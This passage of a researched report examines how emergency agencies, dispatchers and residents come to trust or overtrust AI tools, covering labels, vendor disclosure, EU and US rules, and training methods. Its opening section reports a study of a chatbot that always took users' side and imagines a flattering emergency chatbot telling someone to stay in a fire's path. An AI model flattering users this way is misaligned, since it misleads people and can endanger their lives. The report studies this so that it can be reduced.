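Warnings about chatbots have been less successful. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. The notice "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. A notice that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. It did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

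The findings may not apply to wildfires, because the study concerned quarrels with friends and used a 2024 version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to flatter. But people also look for reassurance in disasters. Someone reluctant to leave home could ask a chatbot whether the fire will really cross the highway, and a flattering answer might persuade that person to stay even if the chatbot displays a banner advising caution. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest improving the model's behaviour as another way to reduce the harm. For a city that offers residents an emergency chatbot, that would mean testing how it responds to people who want to hear that they can stay.

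### Following a robot out of a building

People in immediate danger may have no time to judge whether the source of guidance is reliable. In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, people in a simulated fire evacuation followed a robot that had just failed. Nichele, Weerawardhana and Lu (2025), in *Taking a leap of faith*, cite it as a study of overtrust. The robot is old now, but the overreliance came from human behaviour, so better robots would not necessarily reduce it.

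A later study at the University of California, Merced, also found that people were too ready to follow a robot, though it was not a replication. According to Lab Manager, about two-thirds of the participants changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them about simulated life-or-death decisions. The robots' advice was random, and the researchers had told participants that the robots had limited abilities and could be wrong.

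The cost of following random advice is easy to calculate. Suppose someone choosing between two exits would be right 70% of the time alone. Random advice disagrees with the first choice half the time. If the person switches in two-thirds of those cases, the chance of ending up at the right exit is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (⅔ × 0.3 + ⅓ × 0.7) ≈ 0.57

People still relied on the advice in this way after being told it could be wrong. Like a general accuracy figure or an AI label, that warning may have given them no way to judge whether a particular piece of advice was wrong.

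Nichele and colleagues use the term "instantaneous trust" for trust that forms quickly, without time or experience to build on. They describe a 2024 study in which Weerawardhana and others examined what makes people follow a robot's instructions in an emergency. Most participants complied. The most persuasive information was the reputation and relevant expertise of the "guarantor", the human responsible for the robot. Participants did not need a "guarantee", an assurance that the instruction was correct.

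Someone in a smoke-filled corridor can't check a floor plan, so it may be quite reasonable for them to ask who is responsible for the robot instead of asking for proof. A fire service has a reputation to protect. But that reputation is evidence about the robot only if the fire service has tested it, and putting the service's badge on an untested robot would raise compliance just as much.

Nichele and colleagues surveyed 26 British emergency professionals between February and August 2023, 17 of them from fire and rescue services, to learn how rescuers win trust immediately. The respondents thought autonomous systems could help rescue operations by communicating with the public. They wanted spoken instructions to be concise and informative, reinforced by gestures and other nonverbal cues. They also raised unresolved problems with reliability, accountability, adaptability and cost. Their advice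 draws on experience that researchers in this field often lack, that of getting frightened people to move. However, people will follow a drone that gives calm, concise instructions whether or not it is sending them the right way, so the drone's reliability has to come first.

Real evacuees also respond to more than one source. *Understanding Multi-Referent Trust in AI-Supported Evacuations* (2025), a study of transparency and altruism, observes that research has focused on one person's trust in one AI agent. A family leaving a flooded street may have to weigh an AI-generated route against a police officer at the junction and neighbours driving the other way. Clear information about the route might make little difference if the neighbours turn back.

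### Should agencies label AI-written warnings anyway?

An agency that asks people to leave their homes owes them an honest account of where the request came from, whether or not disclosure raises their trust. Many of them also want to know. If trust falls when they learn that AI was used, some of the earlier trust rested on a mistaken belief about who wrote the message. An agency that hid its use of AI to preserve that belief would be trying to control how residents react rather than inform them.

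Disclosure also supports accountability. If an evacuation order sends cars towards a closed bridge, investigators need to know whether an official chose the road, a language model invented it, or someone approved a draft without reading it. They can't learn this from the label "generated by AI", which may even suggest that nobody is responsible. A record of who approved the message and what the AI contributed is much more useful.

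The strongest objection is that an AI label might lead to deaths. If it led one person in a hundred to ignore an evacuation order covering 20,000 people, 200 people would stay in danger. The experiments described here neither show nor rule out an effect of that size, because they measured ratings, learning and intentions, not evacuation. The losses of credibility they measured were small. An agency also takes a risk by staying silent, because the CDC experiment suggests that being exposed harms its reputation more than disclosing early.

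Where the law allows, agencies can reduce the conflict by putting the disclosure where people have time to read it. Sutton notes that American phone alerts can carry a web link. The alert could name the agency, as any complete warning must, and link to a page explaining how AI helped and which official approved the text. The agency could also announce its policy before the season starts. Few people would open the link during a fire, so this is less open than a notice in the message, but it leaves the 90 or 360 characters for the hazard and the way out.

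A specific disclosure would also be more useful than a general one. The Austin team found that AI struggled with regional variations and with words with no equivalent in another language. If a Vietnamese-speaking resident reads that the city's forecasters issued a flood alert and that AI translated it, the resident has good reason to believe the flood is coming and to check the name of the shelter.

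## Do vendors' statements and the law give agencies the information they need?

An agency can tell its staff and residents only what it knows about a tool, and it learns most of that from the vendor. The vendor's statements can help responders calibrate their trust only if those statements are true, specific and relevant to the local job. The agency can see at once whether a statement is specific. But it needs a test to find out whether the statement is true, and knowledge of the local buildings, rivers or callers to judge whether it is relevant.

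### What vendors write when governments ask

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI vendors tell American state and local governments. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies, asks vendors to complete a FactSheet of 23 open questions about topics such as training data, performance and intended use. The researchers studied 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials. Their examples come mostly from everyday government work, such as reviewing building permits, rather than emergency response.

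Two researchers scored the answers using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. An answer with little or no relevant information scored 1, and one with some information but few specifics scored 2. A score of 3 required specifics, which for performance meant the test method, the results, who ran the test, and when the vendor would repeat it.

| Subject | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 |
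|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Performance and testing | 21 or 22 | 17 or 18 | 0 |

The paper gives both 21 and 22 as the number of lowest scores for performance, and the other figures in that row follow from them. Vendors did better at describing what their tools were for, with 16 of the 39 scoring 3. An official could therefore often learn what a tool was meant to do, but seldom how well it worked.

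Of the 21 vendors that reported no performance results, 18 named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a figure. Other vendors gave a figure but described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". No vendor reported results on a public dataset, which an outsider could have used to repeat the test.

One vendor's statement, which earned a 2, said that its office chatbot had a precision of 79.5% and a target of 90%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 89% if that figure came from 35 right answers out of 44, but only from 78% to 81% if it came from 3,498 out of 4,400. A buyer who doesn't know the number of questions can't tell whether the chatbot is close to its target. The buyer also can't tell whether the questions resembled those that staff would ask.

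Another vendor answered the performance question by reporting that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. That matters to agencies, but staff can also save time by no longer checking what the software writes.

### A vague answer and a specific one

The next table shows one answer about training data at each score.

| Tool | The vendor's answer, in brief | Score | What a buyer still doesn't know |
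|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of objects in cities | We built our datasets from in-house and commercial sources by proprietary methods | 1 | What the images show, and where |
| Chatbot for residents | We used web pages that our government customers had published | 2 | Which governments, and how old the pages are |
| Writing assistant | We use a random sample of text from free personal accounts, with identifying details removed | 3 | How well the tool handles official writing |

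Even the top-scoring answer is mostly about privacy. An emergency manager who wanted help with evacuation orders would learn from it that the assistant's training text came from personal accounts. The manager would then have a reason to check the assistant's drafts carefully, but would not know which mistakes to look for.

One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". If the vendor of the hurricane damage model gave that answer, the team in the earthquake city would have no reason to inspect the apartment blocks first. The team would have a reason if the vendor added one sentence saying that the images showed one- and two-storey American houses after four hurricanes, and that nobody had tested the model on taller buildings.

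The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was true, and the coalition's reviewers mainly check that a FactSheet is complete. A determined buyer may be able to learn more than the scores suggest, because the coalition publishes many FactSheets and a vendor might say more in a private meeting. But these vendors all chose to take part in a disclosure scheme, and companies that don't may be less forthcoming. Kuehnert and colleagues did not test whether agencies with better FactSheets bought better tools.

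### Why vendors leave so much out

Vendors told the interviewers that anything they write to a government may reach their competitors through public records laws. One said its methods were "our edge" and that it would not put them on the FactSheet. Small firms without legal departments were especially cautious. Many vendors also saw the FactSheet as an advertisement, since it may be the first thing a potential customer reads about the product.

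Some vendors can't give agencies the information because they don't have it. For example, a company that builds its product on another firm's language model may not know what data that firm used.

Neither problem is a full excuse for leaving out performance results. A vendor can report that its damage model misses half of collapsed apartment blocks without revealing how the model works, and it can measure this without knowing what an upstream developer did. Vendors more likely leave the number out because it would put off buyers, especially if competitors wrote only "high accuracy".

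One official told the interviewers that she did not care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem. That is a reasonable position for most buyers, but it makes test results more important, because they are the evidence that the AI solves the problem.

Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using FactSheets to start a conversation rather than to judge a tool. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. An official could ask who the reviewers are, how many cases they see and how often they change the result.

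### What the emergency management market reveals

The research organisation RAND looked for similar information about products that emergency managers might buy, and identified 1,179 products from 717 companies (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*). It gathered public information between October 2025 and March 2026, using language models to collect much of it and people to help verify it.

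| What a buyer might ask | What public sources showed |
|---|---|
| Does it work without an internet connection? | 78% of products need a continuous connection and 10% can work fully offline |
| Do other organisations use it? | Nearly three-quarters of products have documented use at multiple sites or worldwide |
| Can we get technical help at night? | 68% of companies do not advertise round-the-clock help |
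| Does the company claim to follow a recognised AI governance standard? | Under 1% of products carry such a claim |
| What will it cost? | Seldom clear, even after a long search |
| How often is it right? | Outside the scope of the review |

The review describes products but does not evaluate them, so it gives no accuracy figures. Jensen and colleagues warn that wide use does not show that a product performs well. The most widely used products are often general office tools, and their customers may never have used them in a disaster. More than 40% of all the products in the review are not designed specifically for emergency management.

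The figure for governance standards covers ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, and a voluntary framework from the American standards agency NIST. Independent auditors can certify a company against the ISO standard. The NIST framework has no certification, so nobody can independently confirm a company's claim to follow it. A company may follow either one without advertising it. Even an ISO certificate would show only that an auditor had examined how the company manages AI, not how often a flood model misses a flood.

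Jensen and colleagues propose standard product disclosures, like the nutrition labels on food, and an independent clearinghouse that evaluates products. The National Research Council had already recommended what it called "Consumer Reports for disaster managers" in 2007, but the RAND team found no prominent equivalent for AI.

A label like those on food would make products easier to compare, but a damage model's accuracy, unlike a food's sugar content, depends on where it is used, because buildings differ from place to place. A useful label would have to list results by hazard, region and type of building, with blanks where nobody had tested the product. The clearinghouse could fill in some of those blanks, which a vendor has little reason to do.

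### Questions for the vendor

In Aspen Digital's criteria for choosing a tool, Greenberg and Anderson suggest asking, for example, whether the agency can try the tool before fully adopting it, how prone the tool is to error or misuse, and whether the agency could keep working if the technology failed. The risk of error comes only eleventh of the 14 criteria, behind data security.

None of the questions is directly about the data the vendor trained the tool on or the kinds of places where it tested the tool, so a manager could add questions about both. A vendor can simply say "yes" to "Has it performed well in the real world?" It is harder to answer "Which of your customers has used it after an earthquake, and what did it miss?" without giving specifics. Jensen and colleagues likewise advise buyers to ask which sites use a product and to contact them. An emergency manager in another county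 isn't trying to sell the product, though a customer the vendor chose as a reference is probably a satisfied one.

These questions take time, which small agencies lack. In *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), the Markle Foundation, the sponsor of both projects, promises a playbook for evaluating tools, along with training and pilot projects.

### What scientists want developers to document

The fullest case for documentation in this field is *Cultivating trust in AI for disaster management*, an opinion article in the Earth science magazine Eos (2025) that first appeared online in September 2024. Monique Kuglitsch and four co-authors want developers to publish where their training data came from, how they processed it, and what is missing or biased. They also want a short file, called a model card, that describes the modelling methods, decisions and limitations. They say users of a deployed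 tool should know how uncertain its output is and what threshold triggers a warning, and they call for regular independent audits with public results.

The main example in a 2024 paper is Google's earthquake alert system, which pools motion readings from Android phones and sends alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more. During the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria, people reportedly received the alerts only patchily. Conditions should have favoured the system, since the largest shocks were far above the threshold, the region had many Android users, and at night most phones were probably lying still. According to the paper, Google had released too little information for outsiders to tell whether the fault lay in training the model, detecting the earthquake or sending the alerts. The paper contrasts this with ShakeAlert, a US Geological Survey system whose workings are much more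 open.

The distinction would matter to a civil protection agency, which should not count on the system for the next large earthquake if it had underestimated earlier ones. If the system had detected them properly but the alerts had failed to arrive, the agency might look at phone networks and settings. Documentation can help only by informing what agencies and engineers do beforehand, because a sleeping resident could not have used it in the seconds before the shaking.

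The Eos article is less convincing when it presents transparency as a way to build trust and explanation methods as a way to justify a model's decisions. Trust is worth building only in a tool that works, and explanations have often led people to accept wrong advice. The article's proposals for audits and for stating limits don't depend on either claim.

Europe's science academies are more concerned about too much trust. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review for the European Commission, argues that overconfidence arises when users don't understand whether a model suits the present crisis, how reliable its output is, and whether they can change or reverse the action it suggests. In its view, a shortage of explanations is not the cause. The review recommends local tests, records of failures, and model cards that state the intended context, all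 before a crisis. During a crisis, it says, teams need uncertainty ranges, cues for when not to use the tool, and a clear procedure for overruling it.

This advice fits the experimental evidence better than a general call for explanations, but it is mostly expert judgement. The working group finished in under six months and found little evidence on how responders adopt AI, so it drew on medicine and other fields. It also found no evidence on how much human control different crisis tools need.

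According to Academia Europaea's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management*, the European Union's chief scientific advisers want an inventory of AI tools, particularly those already in use, and recommend comparing the tools' value and risks with those of other options. That comparison would be useful to a manager, who needs to know both how often a flood model is right and whether it beats the existing forecast.

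### Emergency calls under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these recommendations legal duties, but only for certain tools. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. As SAPEA explains, these include AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, or decides who gets help first. They also include systems for triaging emergency patients. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software would probably count as high-risk.

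General tools for early warning, situational awareness and risk prediction are not on the list unless they directly affect dispatch. An emergency manager using a flood forecast may therefore have weaker legal rights to information than a dispatcher using a call alert, even though the forecast could affect thousands of people. Tools that a country uses for national security or defence are exempt altogether.

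The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 according to Cooley, took effect on 27 July. According to Leaseurope, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to all of Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, so it covers agencies as well as vendors. The original 2024 Act also gave systems already in service with public authorities until August 2030 to comply. A dispatcher could therefore work with an older system for years before these duties cover it.

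### From the purchasing office to the console

Under Article 13 of the Act, a vendor must supply instructions that state a high-risk system's purpose, its accuracy, and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include relevant information about the training and test data. These requirements cover much more than most vendors wrote on their FactSheets. But the instructions go to the "deployer", which in an emergency call centre is normally the organisation, and Article 13 does not require the vendor to put them on the dispatcher's screen.

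| Duty | Who must carry it out | What reaches the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation (Article 11) | Vendor | Nothing directly, since it is for the authorities |
| Assess the system before sale (Article 43) | Vendor | Nothing directly |
| Supply instructions with accuracy and limits (Article 13) | Vendor | Whatever the agency passes on |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Vendor | Controls and information on the screen |
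| Assign trained people with authority to oversee it (Article 26) | Agency | Training and authority, if the dispatcher has this role |
| Tell workers before using the system (Article 26) | Agency, as employer | The fact that the system is in use |

Article 14 comes closest to addressing calibration. It requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. But an agency could assign oversight to a supervisor who reviews a sample of calls the next morning. The supervisor would then be trained, while the dispatcher who has to decide whether to believe an alert might get only a short introduction to the software.

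Accuracy figures also have to be adapted to each centre before dispatchers can use them. Suppose two centres buy software with the same sensitivity and specificity as Copenhagen's. In the first, which also takes police calls, 0.3% of calls involve a cardiac arrest, so about 9% of alerts are right. In the second, which takes only medical calls, 1.5% do, so about 33% of alerts are right. The vendor could give both centres the same accurate instructions, and dispatchers would still have to learn from someone else how often to believe an alert.

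The Act also relies heavily on vendors to check their own systems. For most high-risk uses in Annex III, including emergency call triage, Article 43 lets the vendor do the assessment without an outside body. Authorities can demand the documents later and punish false statements, so vendors have a stronger reason to be accurate than they do with a voluntary FactSheet. Kuehnert and colleagues consider it an open question whether mandatory disclosure will make vendors more candid or more cautious.

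### American federal rules

In an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, the US Office of Management and Budget set rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum required federal agencies to test such systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them and provide human oversight. It also required agencies to train operators to interpret the output and act on it, which affects operators more directly than any document kept by a purchasing office.

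These rules bound federal agencies, such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the National Weather Service, but not the county that answers a 911 call or orders an evacuation, even if it bought the same software. A county can still write similar duties into its contract by requiring the vendor to provide error rates by type of call or building, notice of every update, and a one-page summary of known failures for the staff who will use the tool. A large city has the bargaining power to insist on these terms, but a county with one emergency manager may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

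## What helps responders rely on AI appropriately besides disclosure?

A one-page summary of a tool's failures helps a dispatcher only if she remembers it during a call. Agencies can also have staff practise on old cases, commit to an answer before seeing the software's, or check certain outputs before acting. The software itself can interrupt people who seem to rely on it too much. Researchers have tested most of these methods, but seldom on responders.

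### Practice on cases with known answers

People can learn from an AI adviser's record how far to trust it, but they may need someone to tell them each time whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the adviser's record made no reliable difference.

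Feedback did not fully protect people. In the first experiment, with 123 students, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them on a fifth question they felt unsure about. They had noticed its errors, rating how often it was wrong at 5.6 out of 7. But the feedback had taught them about the adviser as a whole rather than which of its answers to reject. On the fifth question, the adviser was right for about half of all the students, whatever its record, and the conversation left them no more accurate (47%) than before (51%).

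Responders rarely get such prompt feedback at work, but training on old cases can provide it. A 911 centre could play recorded calls with known outcomes, show the software's alerts, have the dispatcher decide what to send, and then reveal what was wrong with the patient. An afternoon of recordings could include more correct alerts than the seven or so that each Copenhagen dispatcher saw in 16 months. The training would take staff off duty for a few hours but would not lengthen real calls.

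Trainers would need to include AI failures in the practice cases deliberately. If a tool is right 95% of the time, 20 cases picked at random have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no errors, and a trainee could leave thinking the tool infallible. Trainers would also need to tell trainees how rare these failures are in real work, because a practice set in which half the alerts are wrong could teach dispatchers to ignore good ones. Pairs of similar calls might teach the most, such as two in which the caller reports "snoring", one about a person who is asleep and the other about a person in cardiac arrest.

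Showing people an AI's mistakes is not always enough to make them rely on it appropriately. *To Err Is AI!* tested a training exercise in which people used explanations to find faults in an AI system. The exercise did not improve their estimates of the system's performance or help them rely on it more appropriately. A review, *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, concludes only that obvious errors can "sometimes" help people calibrate their trust. None of this research tested having a tool's future users practice on archived emergencies.

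### What Nashville learned from training call-takers with AI

The closest account from an emergency service concerns AI used for training. In *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, Chen and Ma (2026) describe a system they built with Nashville's emergency communications department. A language model plays the caller over ordinary telephone equipment, and software then marks the trainee against 1,651 protocol requirements. Over six months, 190 people completed 1,120 sessions, and the system logged 98,429 interactions. The trainees were not deciding whether to follow AI advice on a live call, so the results are not evidence about that kind of reliance, but they do show how users and developers can discover a tool's limits together.

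Once the trainers had tried a working prototype, it became clear that varying the callers mattered more than adding types of incident, which the developers had first assumed would improve the training. A heart attack is a very different exercise when the caller is panicking and speaks little English. The trainers had asked for "more realistic" scenarios but could not define this until they had something to criticise. They then brought in clips of real calls to show what they meant.

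The developers also learned that a language model could not reliably mark a whole call. In an early test, one model's success rate fell from 78% to 42% when its input text grew by two-thirds. So the team worked with experts to turn the protocol into precise conditions, such as asking for the address within the first three turns. The model now checks only narrow points, such as whether the call-taker asked for an address, and ordinary logic handles the rest of the marking. On 1,244 real calls, this method's results matched experts' judgments about 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the best method that used only a language model.

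Trainees could report errors in the marking, but 28% of their reports turned out to be about their own mistakes. Quality assurance staff compared each report with the recording before the developers changed anything. One trainee complained of getting no credit for verifying an address, but the recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address without confirming the spelling or the cross-streets. Checking each report let the developers avoid loosening correct marking while still finding any real faults among the other 72%.

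Trainees disputed the marking more often in complex scenarios. Complaints about a tool might therefore increase during a disaster even if the tool works as well as usual.

The study comes from one city, and its authors built the system. They did not test whether trainees later handled live calls better. But an agency could use the same review procedure for live advice. If dispatchers reported doubtful alerts and someone compared them with the recording and the ambulance crew's findings, dispatchers and the vendor would learn where the software fails.

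### Deciding before the AI does

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case instead of accepting the AI's answer by habit. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think*. In one, people decided first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The simulated AI was correct about three-quarters of the time.

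| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that people's accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing apparently made people reject more of the AI's suggestions, both wrong and correct.

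Requiring people to decide before they see the AI's answer takes time. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured the delay in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to aliens. When their 159 online participants had a timer on the screen, those who saw the AI's answer at once took 39 seconds per puzzle and those who decided first took 56. Deciding first lowered overreliance from 56% to 42%, but average scores were similar (0.72 and 0.75 out of 1). At those rates, a person would finish 92 puzzles an hour and score 66 points when shown the AI's answer at once, compared with 64 puzzles and 48 points when deciding first. A dispatcher with a queue of callers might reasonably prefer the faster method, unless mistakes did much more harm than delays.

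In a second experiment with 316 people, those who saw the AI's answer first were faster under a timer but overrelied on the AI more often. Without a timer, the order made no significant difference to time or overreliance. Forcing responders to decide before they see the AI's answer may therefore be most useful when they have the least time for it.

Later tests gave mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing methods, tested in an experiment with 373 participants, did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Ashktorab and colleagues found that forcing improved the overall quality of the answers people wrote with a language model, but did not significantly reduce the damage when the model made things up. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen overreliance in some settings.

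A well-chosen question may work better than a delay. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-generated plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both questions did not help further. However, people thought the question about changing a step was more helpful.

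An emergency manager could use the same method on an evacuation plan drafted by a chatbot. If asked what the plan assumes, she might notice that it needs the north bridge open and call the highway department. There is more time for this in an hour of planning than during a phone call about a man who has collapsed. Copenhagen's dispatchers were already questioning the caller when an alert arrived, so they had in effect begun to decide first, with no clear benefit.

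### Prompts for people who rely too much or too little

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, designed software that intervenes only when someone's choices suggest misplaced trust. Let *r* be the chance that the tool gets the current task right and *h* the chance that the person would get it right by hand. Let *r′* and *h′* be the person's own estimates of these. Then

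overtrust: *r′* > *h′* although *h* > *r*

undertrust: *r′* < *h′* although *h* < *r*

Software cannot observe *r′* or *h′*, but it can infer which is larger from what the person does, because someone who hands a task to the tool presumably expects it to do better. To detect overtrust, the software works as follows:

1. Record whether the person used the tool or did the task by hand.
2. Estimate whether the person or the tool would do better in the present conditions.
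3. If the person used the tool but would have done better by hand, flag the choice.
4. If this choice and at least one of the previous two have flags, show a prompt.
5. Repeat for the next task.

In the experiment, online participants flew a simulated drone along a road and decided at each stop whether to let it look for potholes or to inspect the photograph themselves. The drone was 90% reliable until a thunderstorm cut this to 50%. A gauge on the screen showed the drop, but people who saw only the gauge inspected 22% of the later photographs themselves. People who also got the written prompt "This choice might not be a good idea" inspected 63%. A warning triangle, a falling tone and a cartoon drone with expressive eyes had smaller effects.

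Accuracy during the storm was 72% with the written prompt and 60% without any, but the differences in accuracy among the groups were not statistically significant. (A measure of how well people and drone together told roads with potholes from roads without them did improve significantly.) People were right on about 88% of the photographs they inspected themselves during the storm. If they chose photographs for inspection without any idea which ones the drone would get wrong, their expected accuracy would be

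with the prompt: 0.63 × 0.88 + 0.37 × 0.50 ≈ 74%

without it: 0.22 × 0.88 + 0.78 × 0.50 ≈ 58%

These are close to the observed figures. The prompt seems to have worked by making people do more of the job themselves, not by helping them spot the drone's errors. Manual inspection was also slower, at an estimated 15 seconds instead of 10. The results include only the 116 of 194 participants who got far enough along the route, and the experiment did not test undertrust.

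The method's main weakness is the second step, which requires the software to identify when a person would do better than the tool. Okamura and Yamada knew when this was the case because they controlled the weather in their experiment. An agency might estimate it from past floods, but it would have no such data after the county's first earthquake, and the software could fail to warn people who were following a bad map.

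Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, avoided this problem by asking participants how much they trusted the AI. Some participants were medical doctors, whose work is closer to a paramedic's than that of most people in these experiments. The doctors diagnosed 30 invented patients. For each one, they made an initial diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's advice, and then saw the right answer. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Their trust still rose too high and fell too low, even though they saw the right answer after every case.

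The researchers then varied what the AI displayed according to the user's trust. When trust was above 8 out of 10, the AI added reasons why it might be wrong. When trust was below 5, it gave reasons why it might be right, and users had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. Across doctors and lay people answering science questions, the reasons for doubt cut overreliance by 10–23% at moments of high trust, and the supporting reasons cut underreliance by 13–31% at moments of low trust. Both generally worked better when shown only at those moments than when shown every time. Showing doctors the supporting reasons on every case made them less accurate.

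A plain 10-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance, though the participants were all lay people. Falsely telling people for 10 seconds that "the AI is thinking" did not help those who trusted it too little.

Each group of doctors had only about 20 members, recruited online. A larger obstacle to using the method in a control room is that participants had to rate their trust after every case, which dispatchers are unlikely to do between emergency calls. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but could not do it accurately enough. Asking dispatchers for a rating once an hour might be practical, but nobody has shown that such old ratings would trigger the prompts at the right moments.

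### Competency standards for the fire service

Agencies could make some of these habits part of the job. Brown, Falkenstein-Smith and colleagues argue in *The fire service needs an AI competency framework* that a class on writing prompts is not enough, and that firefighters also need attitudes such as curiosity, scepticism and accountability. The four authors are a retired division chief, a fire researcher at the standards agency NIST, a former maker of thermal cameras and a serving battalion chief. In a companion article, *From prompting to performance*, Brown and colleagues turn this into tasks at four levels, which are based on the work a person does with AI rather than on rank.

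| Level | Meant for | One of the proposed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Everyone | Recognise invented or biased output |
| Operations | People who use AI in their work | Check output for accuracy and against policy before using it |
| Specialist | Analysts, IT staff and AI programme managers | Test systems against defined performance standards |
| Strategist | Managers | Design oversight that allows for AI's tendencies, such as overconfidence |

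This list of tasks is a proposal that has not been adopted as a standard, and the paper reports no trial of it. Its examples involve documents and meeting notes more than fires, which matches how most chiefs now use AI. Most of the tasks that deal with AI output are about catching bad output, and hardly anything in the list would help identify a firefighter who rejects good advice.

"Recognise invented output" is also hard to test without a pass mark. A department could give each candidate 30 minutes to accept or reject 20 AI-written summaries of old incident reports, five of which contain a planted error. To pass, a candidate could be required to find at least four of the errors and reject no more than one sound summary, so that someone who rejected all 20 would fail despite catching every error.

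### Which outputs must someone check, and who may overrule them?

The specialists in the fire service proposal would also identify where a person must review an output before anyone acts on it. Responders may not have time for this, since every method used during the decision takes some. Swaroop's participants needed 17 extra seconds for a puzzle, and an ambulance dispatcher who spent 17 more seconds on every call would keep the next caller waiting.

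Agencies can require checks only for outputs that would do serious harm if wrong and are quick to verify. For example, a wrong address in a call transcript can send the ambulance to the wrong street, while most other transcription errors do little harm. In a centre that takes 300 calls on a shift, reading the transcribed address back to each caller might take five seconds a call, or 25 minutes in total. Reviewing every full transcript for two minutes would take ten hours.

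| | Quick to check | Slow to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Costly if wrong** | Always check, such as the address or the name of a shelter in a warning | Prepare before the disaster, for instance by agreeing which second forecast to consult before evacuating a hospital |
| **Cheap if wrong** | Check when convenient, such as the date on an internal note | Leave unchecked, such as the wording of a routine summary |

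Research gives some support for choosing quick ways to check an AI's answers. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. People may skip a slow check even when the rules require it.

Some of the most dangerous outputs are slow to check, and preparations that look sensible in spring may not suit the actual flood. Requiring staff to check every alert also does not catch the emergencies the software misses, because these produce no alert. An agency can find those only by reviewing a sample of unflagged calls or photographs when staff have time.

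Agencies could also vary how long responders have to decide. Domfeh and Dancy describe a policy by Rastogi and colleagues that gives people more time when the AI's confidence is low and less when it is high. Combined with explanations, the policy improved the accuracy of the human and AI together. It would work badly with an overconfident tool, because people would have less time to catch its mistakes.

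The rules also have to specify who may overrule the software. The dispatcher has heard the caller, while a supervisor may know only what is on the screen, so sending every disagreement with the software to the supervisor could make decisions slower and less accurate. One alternative is to let any dispatcher send more help than the software recommends, but require a second opinion before sending less. This makes sense if missing an emergency is usually worse than sending an unnecessary ambulance, which may not be true when ambulances are scarce.

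The effort needed to accept or reject advice could matter too. If accepting it takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, a busy dispatcher will be tempted to accept. An agency that wants reasons on record could ask for a few words either way, at least for decisions that are hard to reverse.

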